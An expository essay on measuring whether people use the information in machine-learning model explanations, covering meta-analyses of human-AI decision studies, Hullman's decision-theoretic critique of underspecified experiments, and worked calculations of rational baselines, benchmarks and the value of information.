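# Measuring Whether People Use the Information in Model Explanations

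## What an explanation gives its user, and how it can go unused

A model explanation is any display meant to show a user why or how a machine-learning model produced an output. Researchers began building such displays because many accurate models are opaque. A neural network can label a radiograph or score a loan application, but nobody can tell why by reading its millions of numerical weights. The field is called explainable AI, and the branch that studies the internal workings of neural networks is called mechanistic interpretability. The practical hope in both is that a doctor, loan officer or engineer who sees the explanation beside the output will know better when to rely on the output and when to overrule it.

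That hope can fail because the user doesn't get the information out of the explanation, or gets it but doesn't apply it. Either way, the decision is no better than before, so an experimenter who looks only at decisions has trouble telling which happened.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that pushed the model towards its output, such as particular words in a review or a region of an X-ray. The two dominant methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to those changes. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the input features.

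Other displays show similar cases. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) generated two versions for a model that reads chest radiographs, one showing the most similar case with the same predicted label and one showing the most similar case with a different label. Counterfactual explanations are closely related. They describe a small change to the input that would flip the output ("an income £5,000 higher would have turned this refusal into an approval").

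Some explanations give their reasons in sentences. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out, with the help of an AI system's suggestion. Some participants got a text describing how much each fact about the student (grades, credits, tuition debt) had influenced the AI's suggestion. Others got the same content as coloured highlighting in the data table, or as a bar chart. The same explanation can therefore be presented in different formats, and the format affects how people respond.

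The last kind of explanation shows internal features of a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that represents the model's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. Researchers then label these features in plain language. An auditor might see a prompt, the model's continuation and the three most important features, and use them to judge whether the developers trained the model on toxic comments.

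### Small average gains

Many experiments have tested explanations on people, and on average the explanations have made little difference. The best-known synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combines experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Including an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference to either comparison.

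This meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, not 370 studies as Guo and colleagues describe it. One experiment with several conditions can yield several effect sizes. Of the 370, 172 involve explanations, according to a reanalysis of the same papers by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

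This test could also easily miss a modest benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues compared effect sizes from conditions with and without explanations, and those conditions often came from different experiments, with different tasks, participants and models. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, between groups that received AI advice plus an explanation and groups that received AI advice alone. Across 7,706 participants, the explanation added 0.09 standard deviations to accuracy (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move the median participant to about the 54th percentile.

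Even this gain may be an overestimate. In the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The gain was 0.11 for highlighting, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

Given an average gain so close to zero, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention and study other factors, such as the type of task. This advice is sensible if explanations have little to offer, but much less so if they contain useful information that people don't use. An average effect on decisions does not show which is true.

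In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman asks whether users are failing to get the relevant information from the explanation, or getting it and failing to apply it to the task. She proposes stating the task formally, working out how well an ideal user could do on it, and asking people for their probabilities as well as their decisions. She adds that a result may also be disappointing because the task was too easy or too hard to begin with, or because participants assumed a different way of scoring from the one the researchers used.

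### A decision to accept or check

A small invented case makes the terms concrete. A model sorts incoming letters by department, and a clerk sees the department it chose together with the passage that weighed most in the choice. The clerk can accept the sorting or check it by opening the full letter. Sometimes the highlighted passage concerns the subject of the letter. Sometimes it is only the letterhead or the greeting, which suggests that the model has latched on to something irrelevant. Out of 100 letters, the record looks like this:

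| Highlighted passage | Letters | Sorted correctly | Sorted wrongly | Chance of a wrong sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the letter | 80 | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Letterhead or greeting | 20 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| All letters | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |

The *state* is the fact that the clerk is uncertain about and that the decision is scored against, which here is whether the sorting is wrong. The *signal* is everything the clerk can observe before deciding, including the model's prediction and the highlighted passage. The *prior* is the probability of the state before taking the signal into account, which is 20% for a wrong sorting. The *posterior* is the probability after taking the signal into account, calculated from only the letters that share that signal. Of the 20 letters with a highlighted letterhead or greeting, 16 are sorted wrongly, so the posterior is 80%. For letters with a highlighted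 passage about the subject, it is 5%.

A *scoring rule* assigns a score to each pairing of action and true state. Suppose the clerk earns one point for accepting a correct sorting or checking a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. A *decision problem* consists of the states, the actions, the scoring rule, the signals, and the joint probabilities of signals and states (the counts in the table). Guo and colleagues hold that any use of an explanation can be described this way, provided someone can define the true state and the user is uncertain about it when deciding.

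The scoring rule matters because a probability alone does not determine the best action. Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while not ordering it scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1. The expected score of the biopsy equals the probability of disease, so the physician should order it whenever that probability exceeds the fixed amount. If the probability is 30%, the physician should order the biopsy when the fixed amount is 0.2 but not when it is 0.5.

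### From display to decision

The highlighted passage can improve the clerk's score only if the clerk notices and reads it, then forms a probability from it, and then acts on that probability.

People often don't read explanations carefully. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to choose the incorrect answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The 87% probably overstates how often people ordinarily overlook what an explanation says, though. The instruction was in the easiest trial, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and people spent only about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues also concede that they hid the instruction too well.

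Their participants also chose correctly more often with the AI (72.3% of final choices) than without it (65.5% of first choices). But these totals include a group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the suggestion alone may account for most of the improvement. Time spent reading is also a poor measure of whether people use an explanation. Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over twenty seconds, perhaps because people take longer on hard cases.

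It is hard for users to estimate the chance that a prediction is wrong, because few explanations state it. In another post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman writes that with most explanations, users have to compare what the model relied on with their own view of what matters. The clerk, for example, has to know or guess that a highlighted letterhead is a bad sign. Hullman adds that people who rely on SHAP in practice often misunderstand it.

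Another danger at this step is that an explanation may persuade without informing. Spillner and colleagues found that when the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5 compared with no explanation, and the bar chart by 4.9, though both estimates are very imprecise. Highlighting, which presented the same content, had no significant effect. Among participants without prior experience of AI, those who saw the text switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong. The text influenced them considerably but barely helped them tell good advice from bad. These subgroup figures are descriptive, so they illustrate the danger more than they measure it. They also cover only participants' choices, which don't reveal the probabilities behind them.

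Finally, a user may learn something from an explanation but not act on it. A clerk may be sure that a letter is in the wrong pile and still accept the software's choice, because the manager counts letters per hour or because overruling the software feels presumptuous. Or the clerk may apply the wrong cut-off and check only when almost certain of an error. In all these cases the explanation has informed the clerk, but the score does not reflect it.

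### One score, several failures

Suppose three clerks handle the same 100 letters. Anna never looks at the highlighted passages. Bilal reads them all but doesn't know that a highlighted letterhead signals a likely error, so he estimates a 20% chance of error for every letter. Carla reads them too and correctly estimates the chance of error at 80% for the 20 suspicious letters and 5% for the rest, but she is behind on her quota. All three accept everything, and each scores 80 points. A clerk who checked the suspicious letters and accepted the rest would score 92.

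The clerks make identical decisions, so their accuracy is the same and no reanalysis of those decisions could distinguish them. An experimenter would have to collect other data. Asking for probabilities would identify Carla, who would report 80% and 5% where the others report 20% throughout. To distinguish Anna from Bilal, the experimenter could ask which passage the display had highlighted, or make sure that Anna reads it and see whether her answers change.

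The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one clerk may do nothing for another. Anna needs a different display, perhaps one that puts the passage next to the button she has to press. Carla needs a quota that rewards catching errors, or a decision aid (software that sends letters with a highlighted letterhead or greeting for checking unless she intervenes). A brighter highlight or a lesson in what letterheads imply would not help her. Bilal needs to learn that 16 of those 20 letters are wrong, either by being told or by seeing how his decisions turn out.

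Some evidence suggests that many participants in past experiments resembled Bilal. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the Vaccaro meta-analysis had conditions where participants received feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48), but that estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

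This is roughly what we would expect if people can use an explanation only after learning what it implies about the model's errors. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and none of the papers varied feedback within an experiment. Feedback may also have made participants look more closely at the display, in which case some of the gain came from people like Anna.

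## Setting a task on which errors can be attributed

Bilal, the clerk who put the chance of error at 20% for every letter, scored 12 points less than he could have. He is to blame only if someone had told him what a highlighted letterhead implies. Otherwise, 20% was a sensible estimate, and the fault lies with whoever set up his job. Similarly, researchers who say that participants in a user study misused an explanation are claiming that those participants could have done better with the information they had.

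In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) turn this into a test for any experiment that judges people's decisions. The test is whether a rational agent who read the display perfectly could have worked out the best response from what the researchers told participants. If not, a low score is not evidence of bias. The best response is the best choice given the available information, whatever happens afterwards. For example, taking an umbrella because of a forecast isn't a bad decision just because the day stays dry.

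### Writing the study as a decision problem

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether highlights help people catch a text classifier's mistakes. On each trial, a participant sees the label the model gave a document and a highlight showing the passage that most influenced the model's choice, but not the rest of the document. If errors are equally common under every label, the highlight is the only clue to whether the label is wrong.

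The researcher starts with the state, which, as in the clerk example, is whether the prediction is wrong. Determining the state requires knowing the correct label of every document. A study of how people feel about music recommendations fails at this step because there is no correct answer to score a feeling against.

The participant can accept the prediction or check it. Accepting scores 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Checking always scores 0.6. One can think of this as 1 for the right answer, which checking always yields, minus 0.4 for the time it takes. If *p* is the probability that the prediction is wrong, accepting scores 1 − *p* on average. This is less than 0.6 when *p* exceeds 0.4, so the participant should check in those cases.

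Finally, the researcher works out how signals and states go together. The model is wrong 30% of the time. The highlight looks implausible (it falls on a page header, say) in 80% of wrong predictions and 20% of correct ones. Out of 100 predictions, that gives:

| Highlight | Predictions | Correct | Wrong | Chance of error | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 38 | 14 | 24 | 63% | Check |
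| Plausible | 62 | 56 | 6 | 10% | Accept |
| All predictions | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% | Accept |

The 63% comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability that a prediction is wrong and has an implausible highlight by the probability that any prediction has an implausible highlight: (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38. Without highlights, a participant should accept every prediction, since the 30% chance of error is below the 40% cut-off. With highlights, the best action changes for the 38 predictions in 100 whose highlights are implausible.

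### What participants need to know

So far only the researcher has this table. Hullman and colleagues argue that participants need to know the possible states, the actions and the scoring rule, and need enough information to work out the probability of each state after seeing the signal. To work out those probabilities, they usually need the prior and some way to learn what the signals mean. In the example, a short instruction sheet would be enough if it gave the two possible states, the two actions and their scores, the 30% error rate, and how often the highlight looks implausible when the model is wrong and when it is correct.

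If the sheet omits the error rate, a participant might suppose that the model is wrong only 10% of the time. An implausible highlight would then imply a 31% chance of error, so accepting would be the right choice. If the sheet omits what the highlights mean, the participant has no good reason to change their estimate of the chance of error from 30% and should accept everything. Their average score would then be 0.70, although the researcher thinks 0.79 was attainable.

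Researchers can teach participants what the signals mean without quoting percentages by showing labelled examples before the trials begin, though participants then learn only an approximation. Ten practice predictions would include about four with implausible highlights, and there is roughly a one in seven chance that at most one of those four would be wrong. A participant who saw such a sample would have some excuse for accepting predictions with implausible highlights. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend computing the ideal response from the same examples that participants saw. Researchers can also reveal the correct answer after every trial, but participants learn little from each answer, so this takes many trials, and the ideal response shifts as they learn.

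The display can also state the probability of error, so that participants don't need the prior, but a model's overall accuracy, which many studies give, is often not enough. An earlier version of *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) compares two models that participants could not tell apart from the information given. One makes only false positives and the other only false negatives. A user who can correct only false positives, and who overrules each model equally often, may be relying too much on the first and too little on the second.

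An invented study of flight bookings shows how easily a researcher can set a task on which errors can't be attributed. Participants see a flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and "the model's confidence in its prediction". One group also sees a LIME explanation. Participants know that the model is 80% accurate and that each bad booking decision costs them 50 cents, but not how common delays are. The group with explanations follows wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that the confidence figure is based on the flight's details but not on the prediction.

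That objection works if the stated confidence is an average over many flights. A confidence of 80% could then cover predictions of delay that are right 60% of the time and predictions of punctuality that are right 90% of the time. As they state it, though, the objection is weaker, because a model that always makes the same prediction from the same details leaves nothing further to take into account. Their second complaint, that participants have to guess what "confidence" means, holds either way.

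Participants who have all this information can still start from the wrong prior or make an error at any step between seeing the display and making a decision. They may also have misunderstood the instructions, which careful wording cannot rule out. Hullman and colleagues therefore treat any test for one of these errors as a joint test of that error and of whether participants understood the task.

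### When participants have to guess the scoring rule

Suppose the researcher explains everything except the scores. One participant sees an implausible highlight, correctly puts the chance of error at 63%, and assumes that checking is tedious and scores only 0.3. Accepting would earn 0.37 on average, so the participant accepts. The researcher, who intended checking to score 0.6, records this as over-reliance. Another participant assumes that errors are very serious and that checking scores 0.95, and so checks everything, including predictions with plausible highlights. The researcher records this as under-reliance, although both participants read the highlights correctly and chose well given the scores they assumed.

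With many such participants, the data vary because people were solving different problems, and the researcher can't separate this variation from real differences in skill. Averaging over a large sample doesn't help. If half the participants assume 0.3 and half assume 0.6, half of them will accept predictions with implausible highlights, and the results will look like a widespread failure to use explanations.

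The same problem arises when researchers tell participants one scoring rule but judge them by another. A researcher might pay participants under the 0.6 rule but report the percentage of errors they caught. Participants would maximize that percentage by checking everything, which the payment rule discourages. Hullman and colleagues recommend using one rule for both purposes, except when participants report probabilities and the payment rewards honest reports. Researchers often break this recommendation by paying a flat fee. The fee is the same whatever participants answer, so those who care only about money have no reason to look at the display.

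Disclosing everything still doesn't guarantee a useful task. In another hypothetical study, participants read forecasts for ten elections and say whether they would vote in each. They earn 25 cents whenever their assigned party wins a simulated election, but the simulation ignores their vote. Voting is also free, so neither choice is better, yet the researchers rank the forecast displays by how strongly a close race affects whether people vote. If the researchers charged for each vote and explained the simulation, the right answer would always be not to vote, and the experiment would measure how confused people were about the rules.

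### How often studies meet the standard

To see how common these problems are, Hullman and colleagues took a random sample of 46 studies from an existing survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. All had appeared at computing or computational linguistics conferences between 2018 and 2021. For a study to count as giving participants a well-defined problem, it had to meet three criteria:

- The task had a true state about which participants were uncertain.
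- Participants had enough information about how signals and states were related for a rational agent to find the best response.
- The scoring rule gave every possible response an unambiguous score.

Seven of the 46 studies dealt with matters such as perceived fairness or musical taste, to which the criteria don't apply. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of them (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

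An older figure, 6 of 35 studies (17%), is also in circulation, from the abstract that Hullman posted on a statistics blog when the paper first appeared. Most of the apparent improvement comes from a change in what the headline figure counts. The older figure counted only studies that informed participants in every condition, and on that measure the new result is 7 of 39 (18%). The new headline figure also includes three studies that informed participants in only some conditions. The pool grew because the paper now excludes 7 of the 46 studies as outside the scope of the criteria, down from 11.

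The authors also write that "at best, over 70%" of the studies gave participants no opportunity to do well. This is a little harsh, since it counts four studies as failures when their papers didn't contain enough detail to decide. Twenty-five studies (64%) clearly failed.

The count is lenient in other respects. It treats a flat fee as an unambiguous scoring rule, so a study could pass even though its participants had nothing to gain from a good answer. Passing also does not depend on how the researchers later judged the responses, and only 7 of the 39 studies used the scoring rule they had given participants. In the published table of codes, only four studies gave participants enough information in every condition and also judged them by the rule they had been given. One of those four paid a flat fee.

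Even researchers who had set up the problem well rarely compared participants with the best attainable score. Some treated 100% accuracy as the target, though even someone who read the display perfectly could not have reached it. Others told participants the model's accuracy on test data, then showed them a set of cases on which its accuracy was different.

The two coders split the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so a second pair might move a few studies to another category. The sample is also at least five years old, and newer experiments may be better. But the shortfall is too large for a few disputed codes to reverse, and the studies come from the same period as much of the evidence that explanations don't help. That evidence can still show that an explanation failed to raise scores. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised comparison reveals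 the effect of a display even if participants never learned the prior or the scoring rule. But the evidence can't support the further claim that participants had the means to do better and made errors.

### The objection that real decisions are not like this

Doctors are not given the software's error rate and an exact value for the harm of a missed tumour, so an experiment that supplies both may seem to study a different decision from the one it is meant to represent. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. It agrees that studies often leave their decision problems underspecified, but argues that specifying them fully relies on "small-world assumptions", meaning that someone has settled the options and payoffs in advance. On this view, treating studies without a full specification as merely descriptive excludes the situations that matter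 most.

Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving out the payoffs doesn't make participants respond to real ones. A traveller might study a flight's details because she has a wedding to get to, but an online participant looking at an invented flight has no such reason. Without a stated goal, participants make one up, and there is no reason to expect the mixture of made-up goals to resemble the goals of real travellers. Researchers who want to know what real goals are like can study them first and then write them into the experiment's scoring rule.

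I find this convincing as a reply to people who omit payoffs for the sake of realism.

Errors are harder to attribute when no one can define a correct answer. In a comment on Hullman's 2023 blog post *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, a decision researcher named Fintan gave the example of asking people to rank CVs by suitability for a job. Hullman replied that watching recruiters fill a real vacancy is worthwhile descriptive research, but that a laboratory ranking with no stated purpose can't be interpreted. Fintan also pointed out that some errors can be detected without payoffs. He had asked people for the probabilities that Greece, the UK, both or either would leave the EU, and tested whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. This test needs no scoring rule, but it measures only consistency, and someone can give perfectly consistent probabilities without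 having learned anything from an explanation.

If researchers give experts no prior because experts bring their own knowledge, the study also tests whether the experts' beliefs happen to match the dataset. A radiologist from a hospital with unusually sick patients could lose points for expecting more disease than the dataset contains, although her expectation is accurate where she works. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording participants' own judgements before they see the AI's output, and counting those judgements as part of the information available to them.

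Fuller instructions can help researchers interpret behaviour even if they don't change it. Some researchers doubt that they do change it, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) offers some support for this doubt. Its 377 participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the estimate. One group learned how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21, while the other learned neither. Both groups revised their estimates in broadly similar patterns. But Kovach and colleagues note that when people don't know how a signal arises, there is no single Bayesian answer to compare them with unless the researcher makes further assumptions about what they believed. Hullman's post makes the same point about goals. Even if participants act identically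 with and without a stated scoring rule, the researcher knows what they were trying to achieve only when the rule was stated.

When the real payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues propose analysing a class of decision problems instead of picking one. In the running example, the best policy is to check implausible highlights and accept plausible ones for any checking score between about 0.37 and 0.90. A researcher who is confident that the true value lies in that range can say what an ideal user would do without knowing the exact value. Participants still need to know the range. Accepting was right for the participant who assumed a checking score of 0.3, because that is below the range.

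## Working out the best score the information allows

Once researchers have written a study as a decision problem, they can calculate, before recruiting anyone, how well an ideal user would do. The ideal user knows how likely each combination of signal and state is, updates the prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected score. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) worked out the formulas for experiments on charts, and Guo and colleagues later applied them to model explanations.

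Let *S*(*a*, *s*) be the score for action *a* when the true state is *s*. Let *p*(*s*) be the prior, *p*(*v*) the probability of seeing signal *v*, and *p*(*s* | *v*) the posterior. Then:

R0 = maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s*) *S*(*a*, *s*)

RV = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *v*) *S*(*a*, *s*)

Value of information = RV − R0

R0 is the *rational baseline*, the best average score for someone who knows only the prior and so has to pick the same action for every case. RV is the *rational benchmark*, the average score of the ideal user, who can pick a different action for each signal. RV can't be lower than R0, because the ideal user can still pick the same action every time. For the clerks sorting letters, R0 was 80 points and RV was 92.

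In the classifier study, accepting every prediction scores 0.70 on average and checking every prediction scores 0.60, so R0 is 0.70. To get RV, the researcher finds the better action for each kind of highlight and weights its score by how often that highlight appears:

| Highlight | Frequency | Average score for accepting | Average score for checking | Better score × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
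| Implausible | 0.38 | 0.368 | 0.600 | 0.228 |
| Plausible | 0.62 | 0.903 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Total (RV) | | | | 0.788 |

The value of information is 0.788 − 0.70 = 0.088 points per prediction. Out of 100 predictions, an ideal user still accepts 6 that are wrong and checks 14 that are correct. Someone who knew whether each prediction was correct would average only 0.88, because checking the wrong ones takes time. The highlight therefore provides about half the gain that perfect knowledge would.

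The same highlight can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on the scoring rule:

| Score for checking | R0 | RV | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.788 | 0.088 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.826 | 0.126 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.002 |

If checking scores 0.3, the ideal user accepts everything, whatever the highlight looks like. If it scores 0.9, checking everything is almost as good as using the highlight. The highlight helps most when checking scores 0.7, where a user who knew only the prior would have no reason to prefer either action.

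### Why the baseline is the prior

Researchers often compare participants with random guessing. In this study, someone who flips a coin to decide whether to accept or check averages 0.65. Beating that score doesn't show that the highlights helped, because a participant who never looked at them could average 0.68 by accepting 80% of predictions at random, or 0.70 by accepting all of them. Nobody can beat 0.70 in the long run without some information about the individual predictions, so Wu and colleagues use the prior as the baseline.

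A score below the baseline doesn't prove that the participant ignored the highlights. A participant who checks every prediction with an implausible highlight, and 57% of those with plausible ones, also averages 0.68. This participant has read the highlights but is checking too many predictions.

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers need R0 to rule out the possibility that participants did well without the display, even though many experiments don't tell participants the prior. R0 isn't meant to forecast what inattentive people will score. Someone can choose a good fixed action without knowing why it is good, and participants who get feedback may discover after enough trials that one action scores reasonably well.

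Leaving out the baseline can make ordinary results look impressive. Fernandes, Hullman and others asked participants to decide when to arrive at a bus stop, using various displays of the predicted arrival time. They reported that with one display, half of all decisions earned more than 95% of the best expected payoff, and about 80% earned more than 90%. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and picked the same time on every trial would average 92%, 90% or 96% of the best payoff, depending on which of three scoring rules applied.

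Percentages of the best score are also flawed because they depend on where the scale starts. A participant who averages 0.68 in the classifier study reaches 86% of the benchmark. If the researcher adds one point to every score, the same behaviour reaches 94%. Measuring from R0 in units of the value of information avoids this problem. A participant who averages 0.744 has gained half of what the highlight offers, and adding the same number of points to every score doesn't change that fraction.

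### Vetting a study before running it

Because R0 and RV don't depend on any participant's behaviour, researchers can use them to judge whether a study is worth running. In *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments*, Hullman suggests comparing the value of information with the range of possible scores on a trial and with participants' guaranteed pay. If the value of information is small relative to the range, even a good display can improve scores only slightly. Participants also have little reason to look at the display if the value of information is small relative to their guaranteed pay.

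Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study in which participants see a temperature forecast and decide whether to salt a parking lot. Participants lose 10 points if they salt and the temperature stays above freezing, and 100 points if they don't salt and it falls below freezing. They lose nothing otherwise. The expected low is always 5°C, but the forecast's standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees with equal probability. The corresponding chances of freezing are 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% and 15.9%, which average 7.96%.

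Someone who knows only the average should never salt. This costs 100 points in 7.96% of cases, so R0 is −7.96. Someone who sees how uncertain each forecast is should salt for the two most uncertain forecasts and leave the lot alone for the other two. Ice on the unsalted lot then costs an average of 1.35 points per decision and wasted salt costs 4.34, so RV is −5.69. (Wu and colleagues put the cut-off for salting at a 10% chance of freezing. Their scores actually imply 9.1%, but none of the four forecasts falls between the two figures, so the results are the same.)

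The value of information is thus 2.27 points, on a scale from −100 to 0. Wu and colleagues then suppose that participants get $1 per decision, minus one cent for every point they lose. An ideal participant would expect $0.920 without looking at the display and $0.943 after reading it. Reading it earns only 2.5% more, so participants have little financial incentive to study the temperature distribution carefully.

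In the bus study, reading the display was worth 1.8% to 7.4% in extra pay. To raise that percentage, Wu and colleagues recommend subtracting from everyone's payment an amount that almost any participant would earn anyway. In an experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman that shows the effect, participants managed a fantasy sports team and decided whether to pay for a new player after seeing how the player would change the team's likely scores. Reading the display raised average winnings per decision from 1.57 to 1.77 million in game money, or about 13%. But participants received a bonus only for game money above 150 million, and most of what they had below that came from their starting balance and from winnings they could expect without reading the display. The ideal participant would therefore earn $1.66 in real money without the display and $2.17 with it, or 31% more.

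In the sports task, the new player gave the team an average chance of winning of 80.5%, just short of the 81.5% at which hiring became worthwhile. Hiring and not hiring were therefore almost equally good choices for participants who knew only the average, as in the classifier study when checking scores 0.7.

Researchers can also calculate RV separately for each display they plan to compare. In the salting study, a display of only the expected temperature would read 5°C every time, so its RV would be −7.96, the same as the baseline. If participants did worse with this display than with one that included the uncertainty, researchers couldn't conclude that it was harder to read, because it doesn't contain the information. Likewise, if a study compared highlights to similar past cases, the result could reflect which contains more useful information rather than which people use better.

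Hullman describes a study as "dead in the water" when the value of information is small. Large differences between displays may still appear, but only because people do very badly with one of them. For example, if checking scores 0.4 in the classifier study, using the highlight can add at most 0.012 to the baseline. But a participant who misread the highlights, checking the plausible ones and accepting the implausible ones, would lose 0.312.

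Hullman and colleagues say that a study of how well people use a signal needs at least enough statistical power to distinguish an ideal user who has the signal from one who doesn't. In the classifier study, a researcher comparing ideal users with and without highlights would need about 290 independent decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If the group with highlights used them on only half the trials and otherwise accepted everything, the researcher would need about 1,400 from each group. A study with a few dozen participants making a handful of decisions each could easily miss a real benefit.

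All of this assumes that participants respond to pay, and some researchers doubt that they do. One reader of Hullman's post added that participants may not notice when incentives are weak. Wu and colleagues accept that the pay comparison is of little use to researchers who have already settled on a flat fee. But the value of information limits how much a display can help even participants who try their best without pay. Hullman and colleagues argue that when the value of information is small, even a perfectly rational participant has little reason to respond to payment, which may explain why bonuses had no effect in some experiments.

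### A benchmark for people who are not Bayesian

People often fail to update probabilities as Bayes' rule requires, and few participants will attempt the calculation when an explanation highlights a page header. Measuring them against an agent who always updates correctly may therefore seem odd.

The benchmark is an upper limit, however, and this limit doesn't depend on how people think. In the classifier study there are only four fixed ways of responding to the highlight:

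| What the user does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Checks implausible highlights, accepts plausible ones | 0.788 |
| Accepts everything | 0.700 |
| Checks everything | 0.600 |
| Accepts implausible highlights, checks plausible ones | 0.512 |

Anyone whose only clue is the highlight follows one of these policies or a mixture of them, and a mixture can't average more than the best policy in it. The ideal user finds the best policy by calculation, but participants can follow it for any reason. For example, a participant who has never heard of Bayes' rule but distrusts odd-looking highlights will average 0.788.

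Wu and colleagues say they don't intend the framework as a theory of how people make decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the same approach to study people and AI systems deciding together, and it also doesn't require the people to be Bayesian. Hullman and colleagues ask researchers who reject the Bayesian standard to justify their alternative just as rigorously.

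Since the 1950s, perception researchers have used a similar benchmark called an *ideal observer*, a theoretical device that does a perceptual task, such as deciding whether a faint target is present in a noisy image, as well as the available information permits. The researcher specifies the possible states, the images, the responses and the value of each response, and then finds the response with the highest expected value. *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) explains that an ideal observer is meant to identify which properties of the image matter for the task and to provide a standard of comparison, not to model real observers.

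That comparison is usually expressed as *efficiency*, the square of an observer's sensitivity divided by the square of the ideal observer's. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell the two kinds of image apart. *Ideal Observers and Efficiency* (Gold, Abbey and colleagues, 2009) points out that a person may do worse on one task than another because the images contain less information or because the person uses it less well. Efficiency corrects for the difference in information. Dividing by the value of information does much the same for explanations, but a score also depends on where the user sets the cut-off for acting, while sensitivity, at least in the standard theory, does not. The nervous participant who checked too many predictions would lose points without being any less able to tell the highlights apart.

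Ideal observers also help show why people fall short of the best possible score. Researchers can build a known human limitation into the ideal observer, such as blur from the eye's lens, and see how much of the gap between the person and the ideal disappears. They could do the same with explanations. Suppose eye-tracking showed that participants in the classifier study looked at the highlight on only a roughly random half of the trials. An otherwise ideal user with this limitation would average 0.744. If the participants averaged 0.74, nearly all of their shortfall would come from not looking at the highlight.

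Before calling a gap an error, researchers should also consider whether participants understood the task differently. *The Bayesian boom*, an article on Bayesian models in psychology, recommends this.

The objection does somewhat limit what people can conclude from a shortfall, because the ideal user has a patience that real users lack. One display in the sports study was an animation that showed possible outcomes one after another, and Wu and colleagues note that a rational agent would watch it forever to learn the full distribution. Real participants sensibly stop, so although the benchmark shows how much useful information a display contains, a better design or more training might help people use only part of it. Wu and colleagues also concede that if people's behaviour bears no relation to a Bayesian agent's, changing a design to bring the two closer may not work.

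The benchmark is also a limit only for users who have no other information. Some participants will beat 0.788 over a short run by luck. A participant who keeps beating it must be using information the researcher left out of the signal, perhaps because they recognise the documents. Gold and colleagues make the same inference in perception research when a person outperforms an ideal observer given only part of the image.

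### When the method cannot be applied

One of the two kinds of study that Wu and colleagues say their method can't handle is a study in which the state never varies. If every participant sees the same data once, there is nothing to be uncertain about and R0 equals RV. The classifier study would have this problem if the researcher used only documents that the model had got wrong. Checking everything would then be the best policy with or without highlights, and R0 and RV would both be 0.60. Even when the state varies, with some predictions right and others wrong, the highlight can't raise the best possible score if checking scores only 0.3.

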